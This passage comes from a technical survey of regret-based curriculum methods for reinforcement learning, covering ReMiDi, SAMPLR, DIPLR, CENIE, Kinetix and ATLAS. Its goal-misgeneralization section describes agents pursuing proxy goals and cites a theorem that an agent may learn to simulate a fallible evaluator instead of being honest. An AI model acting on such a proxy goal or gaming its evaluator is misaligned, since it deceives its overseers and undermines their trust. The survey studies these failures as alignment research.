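3. Fix the student's behaviour in every situation it can encounter in those levels. A "situation" here means the full history of observations and actions so far.
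4. Solve the minimax-regret game again for the remaining levels, changing the student's behaviour only in other situations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the teacher has supplied every level.

In the example, the first game ends with the teacher supplying the two coin-flip levels and the student guessing. The student must then keep guessing whenever it sees a coin-flip level. The second game contains only the ordinary mazes, which from the start look different from the coin-flip levels, so the student can improve on them and reduce its regret from 0.4 towards 0.05.

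The student could keep its old policy in the new game, so its worst-case regret over the remaining levels can't rise. Its regret in the removed levels stays the same because it behaves the same way there. The final policy therefore has the lowest possible worst-case regret over all levels.

Keeping the student's earlier behaviour fixed can limit how well it does on the remaining levels. If an ordinary maze begins with the same view as the coin-flip levels, the student has to guess there too, at least until the views differ. The result is the lowest worst-case regret among policies that keep the earlier behaviour, which may be higher than the lowest possible for the remaining levels alone.

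### Why the student can't just reconsider

Beukman and colleagues use a bet to show that applying minimax regret again whenever the student learns something new can destroy the original guarantee.

There are two levels, A and B. The student first sees a clue that points to the right level 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which level it is in. A student that follows the clue wins $98 on average in either level. The best possible average in each level is $100, which a student gets by always betting on that level.

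| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on A | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Always bet on B | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Follow the clue | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Ignore the clue and flip a coin | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects the policy that follows the clue. But suppose the student applies the rule again after seeing a clue for A. Level B is still possible, and minimax regret ignores how unlikely it is. Betting on either level now risks a regret of 200, so the student minimizes its worst-case regret by flipping a coin. The same happens after a clue for B. By reconsidering each time, the student ignores the clue and raises its worst-case regret from 2 to 100.

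The procrastinating student in Halpern and Leung's example has a similar difficulty with regret over time. Beukman and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing behaviour only in situations that never arise under the earlier policies and teachers.

### ReMiDi and its tests

The algorithm for this objective is *Refining Minimax Regret Distributions* (ReMiDi). The version Beukman and colleagues tested builds on robust PLR and keeps several level buffers. It fills and replays the first buffer as usual for a fixed number of rounds, 1,000 in the mazes, then starts another. To decide whether to add a new level, it repeats the student's actions in the levels of the earlier buffers. If the student's observations would be identical throughout in one of those levels, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If the histories overlap only in part, the student trains only on the part that differs.

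Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR in four environments, with ten runs per method. Both methods used true regret in the grid and lever tasks.

The first test mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones, where the student had to turn left or right towards a goal it couldn't see. A correct turn earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a student that guessed had a regret of 1, more than any ordinary maze could produce. Robust PLR ended up training almost entirely on T-mazes, and its students did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. ReMiDi replayed T-mazes at first, then moved on to ordinary mazes, and its students solved more of the test mazes.

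In the second test, the teacher could blind the student by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust PLR again chose the levels with irreducible regret almost every time. ReMiDi did better on the test mazes, but Robust PLR's students, which had trained almost entirely blind, still solved many of them. Stagnation doesn't always make a student fail, since some of what it learns in the levels with irreducible regret may carry over.

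In the third test, the student chose among 64 levers, only one of which was correct. In some levels it could see which one, and the reward was 1 or −1. In the others the answer was hidden, and the reward was 10 or −10. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives an average regret of 20 × 63/64, or about 19.7, while always pulling a wrong lever when it is visible gives a regret of only 2. Students trained with either method found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students were always right, but robust PLR's failed because they had hardly ever trained on such levels.

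The last test used four simulated robots. The teacher could choose a walking task with disturbances to the robot's actions, or a guessing task worth 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives average returns for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Return-minimizing teacher | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | **257** |
| Half-cheetah | −16 | −19 | **321** |
| Hopper | 86 | 67 | **193** |
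| Walker | 148 | 126 | **344** |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to contain a lot of irreducible regret and made the stakes of guessing much higher than those of walking. The experiments show that stagnation can happen and that ReMiDi can prevent it, but they give little evidence of how often stagnation happens elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods estimate regret imperfectly. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex.

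### What ReMiDi costs

ReMiDi has to check whether a given history could have occurred in an earlier level. In a deterministic simulator, it can do this by replaying the student's actions. In a stochastic one, the designer has to include the random seed in the level's description or train a model to estimate how likely each history is.

In theory, each game should also reach equilibrium before the next one starts, and there may be as many games as levels. Beukman and colleagues ran between two and four games, each for a fixed time. They also trained a single network throughout instead of freezing a separate policy after each game, so updating it for new levels may change its behaviour in old ones, which the theory requires to stay fixed.

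The refinement has not replaced the original objective. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* still started from the original in 2026. Irreducible regret also weakens the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave about the student's goal, and in 2025 they suggested that a refinement of this kind could repair that guarantee.

### Learning the wrong odds

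A curriculum can also mislead a student about facts the student can't observe, even while giving it plenty of useful practice. Suppose there are two closed boxes and the student may open one. In 80% of the levels it will face after training, the left box holds a prize of 1 and the right box is empty. In the other 20%, the right box holds a prize of 2 and the left is empty. A teacher shows the student both kinds of level equally often.

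| | Average for opening left | Average for opening right |
|---|---|---|
| In use, prize on the left 80% of the time | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| In training, prize on the left 50% of the time | 0.5 | **1.0** |

The student correctly learns that the right box pays better in training. In use, it earns 0.4 per level when it could have earned 0.8. In general, a prize of R_L on the left and R_R on the right makes the left box the better choice if the probability of a prize there is above

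R_R / (R_L + R_R)

which is 2/3 here. The training odds do harm because they are on the other side of this threshold from the true ones.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. This shift matters only for facts the student can't work out from what it has seen. If the boxes were glass, the student could learn to open the full one, and the proportions of the two kinds of level in training wouldn't affect its best choice as long as both appeared.

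A regret-maximizing teacher makes the distortion hard to avoid. At equilibrium in this example, it puts the prize on the left two-thirds of the time, so that both boxes give the same average reward. The student opens the left box one time in three and would earn about 0.53 per level once deployed. This policy satisfies the minimax-regret criterion, but it's a poor result for a designer who knows the prize is usually on the left.

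### Drawing hidden facts at their true rate

The easiest correction is to let the teacher choose everything except the hidden fact, and to sample that fact at its true frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. They tested it in a small dungeon where the student had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time and gave a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana was correct 30% of the time and gave a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple.

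Over ten runs per method, students trained with domain randomization levelled off at an average of about 1.0, because they rarely completed the harder layouts. Robust PLR did worst. Its teacher kept changing how often each fruit was correct, so the best choice kept switching. Robust PLR with naive grounding could still adjust the number of rooms, and its students reached more complex layouts and learned to pick the banana.

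Naive grounding works well here because the correct fruit matters only at the end. Whether a road has invisible black ice, however, affects the whole drive. If the teacher must show ice as rarely as it really occurs, the student gets little practice in handling a skid, but if the teacher shows it often, the student may come to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly even in fair weather.

### SAMPLR

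Jiang and colleagues' method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher show the student any amount of ice but corrects what the student learns from it. The method works as follows in their car-racing simulator.

1. The teacher picks a track with any amount of ice, and the student starts driving.
2. At each step, SAMPLR calculates how likely ice is on the tiles ahead. It starts from the true distribution and updates it with the ice the student has already met.
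3. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator, where it redraws the unvisited tiles using those probabilities.
4. It carries out the student's action in the second simulator, and the student learns from the reward and next state there.

The student therefore skids more often than it would on ordinary roads, but ice on the road ahead is as likely as the true odds imply. In the box example, SAMPLR would redraw the contents when the student chooses, with an 80% chance of a prize on the left. Opening the left box would then earn 0.8 on average in training, however often the teacher had put the prize there.

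In the racing experiment, the true share of icy tiles varied from track to track, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. Updating this distribution only requires adding the number of icy tiles seen to the 1 and the number of clear tiles to the 15. After four icy tiles and six clear ones, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is 5/26, or about 19%.

The table gives average returns on the Formula 1 test tracks, with ten runs per method.

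| Icy tiles | Randomization | Robust PLR | With naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | **618** | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | **393** |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | **195** |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | **−1** |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | **−111** |

SAMPLR's students drove much better on very icy tracks and lost almost nothing under normal conditions. Its advantage was statistically significant at 40% ice and above. Robust PLR did worst in every row. It showed its students less ice than randomization did, probably because clear tracks allow higher returns and so produced higher regret scores. A regret-seeking curriculum can distort training in either direction, so a designer can't assume it will make a student too cautious.

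### What SAMPLR has to know

SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden facts, or enough samples to estimate it. The estimate doesn't always have to be accurate. In the box example, any estimate above 67% leads to the right box, but an estimate of 60% leads to the wrong one. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that it can set to any state, and a way to update the probabilities as the student acts. Jiang and colleagues gave SAMPLR exact probabilities and a perfect second simulator, so their experiment doesn't show how well it would work with learned approximations.

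These requirements bring back some of the need to know probabilities, which minimax regret was meant to avoid. A designer who uses SAMPLR must know the odds of everything the student can't see, though not how often each visible layout will occur.

SAMPLR doesn't prevent regret stagnation either. Beukman and colleagues point out that it assumes the teacher gives every level that can really occur some chance of appearing, whereas a regret-maximizing teacher may supply only coin-flip levels. ReMiDi doesn't adjust for how often each outcome really occurs. If the reward in the coin-flip levels were really on the left 80% of the time, ReMiDi would still fix the student's behaviour at guessing left or right with equal probability. That succeeds 50% of the time, while always going left would succeed 80% of the time.

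## Whether regret-based training teaches the intended goal

A student can learn every skill a task requires and then use those skills for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, so going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and navigated to the corner.

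This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one the designer rewarded. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, describes it as a system's capabilities generalizing when its goal does not. Langosco and colleagues took the term from a group at DeepMind, whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separates the problem from specification gaming, where the reward itself is flawed. The mouse's reward was correct, so its failure was not specification gaming.

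### Competence at the wrong task

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in CoinRun, a Procgen game where a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent usually ran to the end without collecting it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

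A little variety had less effect in the mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the corner of the maze and varied the region's size. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Goal misgeneralization can occur when training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some other goal matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions. A student agent is likely to learn the unintended goal when that goal is simpler or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one.

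They also propose a test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour, that the agent was seeking some reward or that it was following fixed responses with no goal. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation fits better, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when its starting point changed.

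The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition requires low reward but doesn't formally specify what counts as low.

A curriculum can improve an agent's skills without correcting a wrong goal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), improving an agent's model of its environment can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained on increasingly hard mazes with the cheese always in the corner would learn to reach the corner of almost any maze, but it might still go there when the cheese is elsewhere.

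### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether minimax regret prevents this. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. A teacher that looks for high regret should therefore supply such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

They compare the intended goal with a *proxy goal*, such as "go to the corner", and classify levels by what training in them can teach.

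- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets more than C below the best possible return on the intended goal, where C is a constant.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese. A maze with the cheese walled off is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns 0 and training can't favour one goal over the other.

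A distinguishing level doesn't expose every policy that pursues the proxy goal, which is why the word "some" matters in the second definition. For example, a mouse heading for the corner may run into the cheese on the way.

### How a high average permits the wrong goal

The first theorem covers training that maximizes average return, as domain randomization does. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the optimization error, so training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere.

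Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02.

1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level, and that does badly on the intended goal in every distinguishing level.
2. In the 99% of training levels that are non-distinguishing, this policy is also optimal for the intended goal, so it loses nothing.
3. In the other 1%, it loses at most 1 per level.
4. Its average return is therefore at most 0.01 below the best, which is within the permitted 0.02.
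5. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy falls more than 0.5 short of the best average return.

In general, if distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels after training, the policy's shortfall there is more than β × C.

The theorem shows that such a policy counts as near-optimal, but not that a neural network will learn it. Raising α above ε reduces the danger only gradually, because an average shortfall of at most ε across all levels guarantees only that the average shortfall on the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. With ε at 0.02, this bound falls from 0.8 when α is 0.025 to 0.2 when α is 0.1.

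### What minimax regret guarantees

The second theorem covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. It assumes the student can see which level it is in.

1. Because the student sees the level, a single policy can be optimal in all of them. The lowest achievable worst regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level.
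3. Its average regret over any distribution of levels is then also at most 0.02.
4. When the student can see the level, average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return. The policy is therefore within 0.02 of optimal on any distribution over the level space, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't need to guess which proxy the student might learn or which levels would reveal it.

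However, ε measures average error in the first theorem and worst-case error in the second, so the theorems are less comparable than they look. A student that fails in a single maze out of 10^47 easily meets the first standard but not the second. The second theorem turns the problem of teaching the intended goal into a very demanding optimization problem.

The guarantee still holds when the teacher is imperfect. If the average regret on the teacher's levels is at most δ below the highest, the bound rises from ε to ε + δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.10, the student is within 0.12 of optimal.

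Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Suppose a policy is within ε of optimal on every distribution over the level space. One such distribution contains only the level where the policy's regret is highest, so its regret there is at most ε, which makes it an approximate minimax-regret policy. A designer who wants protection against every possible change in the distribution therefore needs an approximate minimax-regret policy, although methods other than regret-based training may find one by luck. A designer who expects only certain changes may not need one.

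If the student can't see the whole level, the bound becomes ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the levels the student meets after training. Suppose the level space includes coin-flip levels with an unavoidable regret of 0.5, but the student later faces only ordinary mazes with no irreducible regret. Then g is 0.5, and a student could ignore the cheese in every maze where reaching it earns at most 0.5 and still satisfy minimax regret. The refinement by Beukman and colleagues could close this gap.

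### Three tasks for a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds adapted from those of Langosco and colleagues. Each was a 13 by 13 grid that the student could see in full, so irreducible regret did not affect the results.

| Task | Common training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
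| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same tile | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

In the third task, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Picking up every key is a good habit when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

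The share of distinguishing levels, α, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, testing every student on distinguishing levels. ACCEL's edits could change the walls and starting position but couldn't turn a common level into a distinguishing one.

Both replay methods ran with two versions of regret. The sampled version subtracted the student's latest average return in a level from the highest return it had ever earned there. The exact version subtracted it from the highest possible return in that level. A shortest-path algorithm found this value for the cheese tasks. For keys and chests, the program checked 21,600 possible collection orders in each level.

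### When each method learned the right goal

For randomization to teach the intended goal, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of training in *Cheese in the corner* and *Keys and chests*, and about 1% in *Cheese on a dish*. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

With the cheese in the corner, every replay method worked at a share of 1%, and some worked at smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with sampled regret was the least reliable replay method.

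Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured success at the proxy goal, to check that the students failed because they pursued the wrong goal. In the cheese tasks, all the students did well in the common levels. In distinguishing levels, the students that missed the cheese tended to reach the corner or the dish instead, so they could still navigate.

The teachers worked by supplying distinguishing levels far more often than the generator did in nearly every setting. At the lowest share of distinguishing levels, a student trained with randomization for 200 million steps sees only about 16 of them among about 1.6 million mazes, assuming each batch contains 256 new mazes, one for each parallel simulator. Robust PLR can replay the ones it finds. ACCEL can also make copies with different walls and starting positions, which quickly fills the buffer with mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

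Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one student from each setting in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting position but the cheese in different places. Students trained with stronger methods or more distinguishing levels succeeded for more cheese positions, but some of them still failed when the cheese was on particular tiles. A true minimax-regret policy would have no such failures.

### Was the comparison fair?

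All methods learned from the same number of steps, but for every training step, the replay methods also simulated about two steps to score levels. A run on either cheese task took about 80 minutes with replay and 40 with randomization.

Training longer with randomization closed only part of the gap. In *Cheese on a dish*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended this training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three runs per setting. At a share of 0.001, the students gradually stopped going for the dish. The extra steps helped less as the share fell further, and at these lower shares randomization still did worse than most replay methods had after 200 million steps.

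The same task was also biased towards the wrong goal. To make the failure clearer, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the cheese's position in one layer of the student's observation and the dish's position in six. When they gave the dish only one layer, every method, including randomization, was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding layers made randomization much less robust but hardly affected the replay methods.

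The thresholds therefore depend heavily on which features the student can detect easily. The result still favours regret, since a designer usually doesn't know which features a network will rely on, and the replay methods worked despite an unhelpful set-up. But neither 1% nor 10% is a general estimate of how much variety randomization needs.

### When the estimate hides the wrong goal

ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than randomization in *Keys and chests*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests in the distinguishing levels, where the student rarely earns a high return by chance. The student's past returns therefore lead to an underestimate of the best possible return.

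This invented example ignores discounting.

| Level | Best return | Student's record | Latest average | True regret | Sampled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 0 |

The level that would correct the student has the higher true regret, but the teacher discards it because its sampled regret is 0. ACCEL then uses its flexibility to fill the buffer with edited copies of the common level, which makes the error worse. In the cheese tasks, a mouse heading for the wrong place probably sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, and one such episode is enough to raise the highest recorded return.

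Scores that rely on a value network could also fail if the network overestimates the student's return. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the network predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. Suppose such a network predicts a return of 0.9 throughout a level with the coin moved, and the student misses the coin every time. Maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the prediction from the student's best past return, would be −0.9, and positive value loss would be 0. Both would rate the level as useless for training, even though it shows that the student learned the wrong goal. The two estimators in the mouse experiments avoided this problem because they used actual returns.

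Maximised negative advantage, the score from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, would also miss the CoinRun example, because it is 0 in any level the student has never solved. It gave good results in mazes with keys, but the paper didn't test for proxy goals, so those results don't show whether the student learned the intended goal.

### Edits that can move the cheese

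In the main experiments, no method could succeed at α = 0 except by luck, because no teacher encountered a distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the edits ACCEL could make. ACCEL created each new level through 12 small edits, and in some versions these could reset the feature that separates the goals, such as the position of the cheese.

| What the 12 edits change | Effect on the share of distinguishing levels | Result |
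|---|---|---|
| Only features that don't separate the goals | Copies stay in the same class as the original | The main version, good at amplifying rare levels |
| As above, but the last edit resets the key feature at the training frequency | A copy is distinguishing with probability α | Less robust than the main version |
| Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of being such a reset | About 35% of copies keep their class | Between the two versions above |
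| The last edit resets the key feature freely | Many copies are distinguishing, whatever α is | Worked even at α = 0 |

In the second version, the last edit to a rare maze with the cheese away from the corner nearly always moves the cheese back to the corner. The teacher then loses the rare maze it had found, which is why copying matters.

Success at α = 0 is less impressive than it may sound, because a designer who lets edits move the cheese could also have placed it at random in a tenth of the training mazes, and randomization would then have worked too. With free edits, though, the designer does not need to know which parameter separates the goals. The designer can make every parameter editable and let the teacher search for the combinations that matter.

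The distinguishing levels don't always have to cover every situation the student will face. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese within a square around the corner in those levels, then tested the students on levels with the cheese anywhere. The replay methods amplified the distinguishing levels and sometimes produced students that went to the cheese wherever it was. Randomization did badly whatever the size of the square.

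### What the designer has to get right

Regret-based training can correct a wrong goal only if it can reach levels that reveal the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned world models now cover a very wide range of situations. But if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, a student that pursues the proxy goal has no regret in any of them, so the teacher can't use regret to detect the wrong goal. They suggest other methods may be necessary in that case, such as letting the agent ask an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

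The reward must also be correct in the levels the teacher chooses, which are often the odd cases a designer is most likely to have overlooked. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, but the camera system that detects cheese also registers yellow sponges. If ordinary mazes contain no sponges, this error goes unnoticed. A regret-maximizing teacher that can add sponges may find mazes with a sponge close by and the cheese far away, which randomization would rarely produce. A mouse that goes to the cheese has high measured regret in these mazes, so the teacher keeps supplying them and trains the mouse to prefer sponges.

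*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related theorem that an agent trained by a fallible evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The proxy goal is then to do what the evaluator will approve. Only levels where the evaluator makes a mistake could distinguish this goal from honesty, and in those levels the evaluator's reward favours the proxy. Letting the teacher search more levels therefore wouldn't help unless someone also corrected the reward.

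### Which goals a student tends to learn

The theorems do not determine which of several near-optimal policies a network will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

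The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which object they chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a designer can't safely assume that either feature will dominate.

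After training on a second target, agents also still favoured features of the first. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned much less about what was new in the second. This could matter for a curriculum that begins with the cheese always in the corner, because the student might still favour the corner after the cheese starts to move. But the mazes behind these results contained only one object at a time, so keeping the old preference didn't reduce an agent's reward. The old preference does reduce reward in a distinguishing level, and the mouse experiments suggest that enough such levels can overcome it. Brown and Young didn't test regret-based curricula.

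No independent replication of the mouse experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the evidence that regret-based training protects the intended goal still comes from one research group's experiments in three small grid worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the approach will improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable teacher should be better at finding or building the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. Their results with exact regret support this, because ACCEL, the more flexible teacher, was also the more robust. But with sampled regret in *Keys and chests*, the more flexible teacher did worse, so a stronger search helps only if the regret estimate is good enough to guide it.

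## Larger and more varied spaces of environments

The cheese experiments worked only when the teacher could generate mazes that revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. A teacher can miss useful levels because its level space doesn't contain them, or because it keeps choosing similar levels.

### High regret does not mean variety

A level's regret score depends only on that level and the student, not on the other levels in the buffer. In the earlier ACCEL example, adding a wall in a far corner left a maze's regret at 0.44, so ACCEL kept both versions. It could keep a thousand more such variants for the same reason, as long as no other levels scored higher. The student would then practise a single skill until it learned the detour, at which point the regret would fall in all of them.

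Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, added a measure of how different two levels are. Comparing the levels' parameters would be misleading, since one extra wall may change nothing for the student or make the maze unsolvable. They instead compare what the student does in each level. Every step gives a pair x, consisting of a state and an action, and the distance between two levels is

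W(ρ₁, ρ₂) = min over ψ of E[(x, y) ~ ψ] d(x, y)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the distributions of these pairs in the two levels, ψ is a way of matching one distribution to the other, and d measures how far apart two pairs are. This is the *Wasserstein distance* in its simplest form. If the student visits tiles 1, 2 and 3 of a corridor in one level and tiles 1, 2 and 5 in another, with the same actions, the matching with the smallest total distance moves only the last tile, by two places, so the Wasserstein distance is 2/3. Two mazes that differ only in a corner the student never enters have a distance of about 0.

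DIPLR measures a level's diversity by its distance from the nearest other level in the buffer, so near-copies score close to 0. It ranks levels by diversity and by estimated regret, converts each ranking into replay probabilities, and samples levels using a weighted average of the two.

In mazes, with ten runs per method, DIPLR scored more than 20% above robust PLR. It also came first on six walker terrains and four racing tracks. A version that used only diversity did at least as well as robust PLR in the mazes and beat it on five of the six terrains, even though it did not use the student's return. However, that version's score does not exclude unsolvable levels. Li and colleagues also left ACCEL out of the comparison. They gave every method the same number of policy updates, although DIPLR must also keep running the student through the stored levels to update its distances.

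Two of the same researchers later criticized DIPLR in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025). Comparing every pair of levels is expensive, and a buffer of 4,000 levels has about 8 million pairs. DIPLR also compares a level only with the current buffer, so a situation the student practised long ago can count as new. Their replacement, CENIE, fits a probability distribution p (a mixture of bell curves) to the student's recent states and actions. The novelty of a level with T steps is

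−(1/T) × Σ_t log p(x_t)

which is high when the level leads the student into situations it has rarely met.

With CENIE, robust PLR solved nearly 50% of mazes on 51 by 51 grids, compared with less than 10% without it. Parker-Holder and colleagues had measured 25% for robust PLR at this size, so the baseline may have been weak. CENIE made little difference to ACCEL on these mazes, but improved it on five of six walker terrains. CENIE also raised the share of possible walker situations that the students encountered, from 43.4% to 55.3% with robust PLR and from 42.5% to 47.6% with ACCEL. CENIE selects for coverage directly, so the better test results are stronger evidence for it than the rise in coverage. Each method had only five runs.

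Variety may matter most early in training. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* argues that almost every level has high regret at that point, so regret barely distinguishes them, and a teacher that concentrates on a few top levels keeps returning to similar ones. Its method first follows random sequences of increasingly difficult levels, then uses regret to choose levels once it has explored widely.

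### Task spaces built for variety

None of these scores can add variety that the level space lacks. DeepMind's XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), was an early attempt at a much larger space. An XLand task combines a game, a simulated 3D world and, in some cases, other players. DeepMind extended the space in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) to train its Adaptive Agent. This agent can attempt a task several times and keeps its memory when the simulator resets the world between attempts, so it can experiment in one attempt and use the result in the next. The simulator rewards the agent only if it satisfies the game's goal. When the agent fails, the missing reward does not show whether the task was possible.

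Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kinetix* that XLand's source code is unavailable. Their own task space is public and uses two-dimensional physics. A scene consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls the motors and thrusters. The same rules can produce a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap, depending on how the parts fit together.

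Every scene uses the same reward, so nobody has to write a new one for each task. The agent earns 1 if a green shape touches a blue one and −1 if a green shape touches a red one, plus a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. The random generator discards scenes that are solved when the agent does nothing, but it can't detect impossible ones. Sampling for learnability, the method of Rutherford and colleagues, filters those out.

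In preliminary experiments, neither PLR nor ACCEL improved on domain randomization, so Matthews and colleagues used sampling for learnability throughout, a method two of them had helped to develop. They trained agents for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-built levels, grouped by size. Without further training, the agents solved most of the small levels but fewer of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, probably in part because larger random scenes are more often impossible to solve.

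The general agent was also a good starting point for further training. In one level, a car has to back away from its target to gather speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that level never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent reached it about 5% of the time at first, and reliably after a little extra training. This pattern appeared in only 2 of the 74 levels, and the car result rests on a single general agent. The level also shows a drawback of the shared reward, because the small reward for approaching the target penalizes backing away.

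### Varying the task as well as the level

Kinetix varies the scene but keeps the goal fixed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues vary both in ATLAS, which pairs a grid of rooms, doors and objects with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". They write each instruction as a *reward machine*, a diagram of states with an event attached to each transition. Reaching the ball moves the machine to its second state, and reaching the red square then completes the task and gives a reward of 1.

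When the generator drew instructions and levels separately, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. An instruction might mention a red door, for example, when the level had none. Students trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing, while robust PLR and ACCEL did well. These two replay methods kept pairs with high estimated regret, and the solvable share of their buffers rose to nearly 100%, even though no program checked the pairs for solvability.

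In another experiment, the generator chose instructions that mentioned only objects present in the level, which raised the share of solvable pairs of level and instruction to 83.4%. Randomization then matched the other methods, and all of them scored about 92% on a test set of 150 hand-designed problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3%. Their earlier advantage over randomization therefore came from finding the rare solvable pairs, and a designer who can write a better generator may not need these methods.

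ACCEL edits both the instruction and the level, and it needs to make several edits at once. Compared with the usual seven to ten edits per copy, its performance fell by about 40% with one edit and by about 15% with three. This is likely because the instruction and the level often have to change together. For example, adding "open the red door" to the instruction is useless until the level has a red door.

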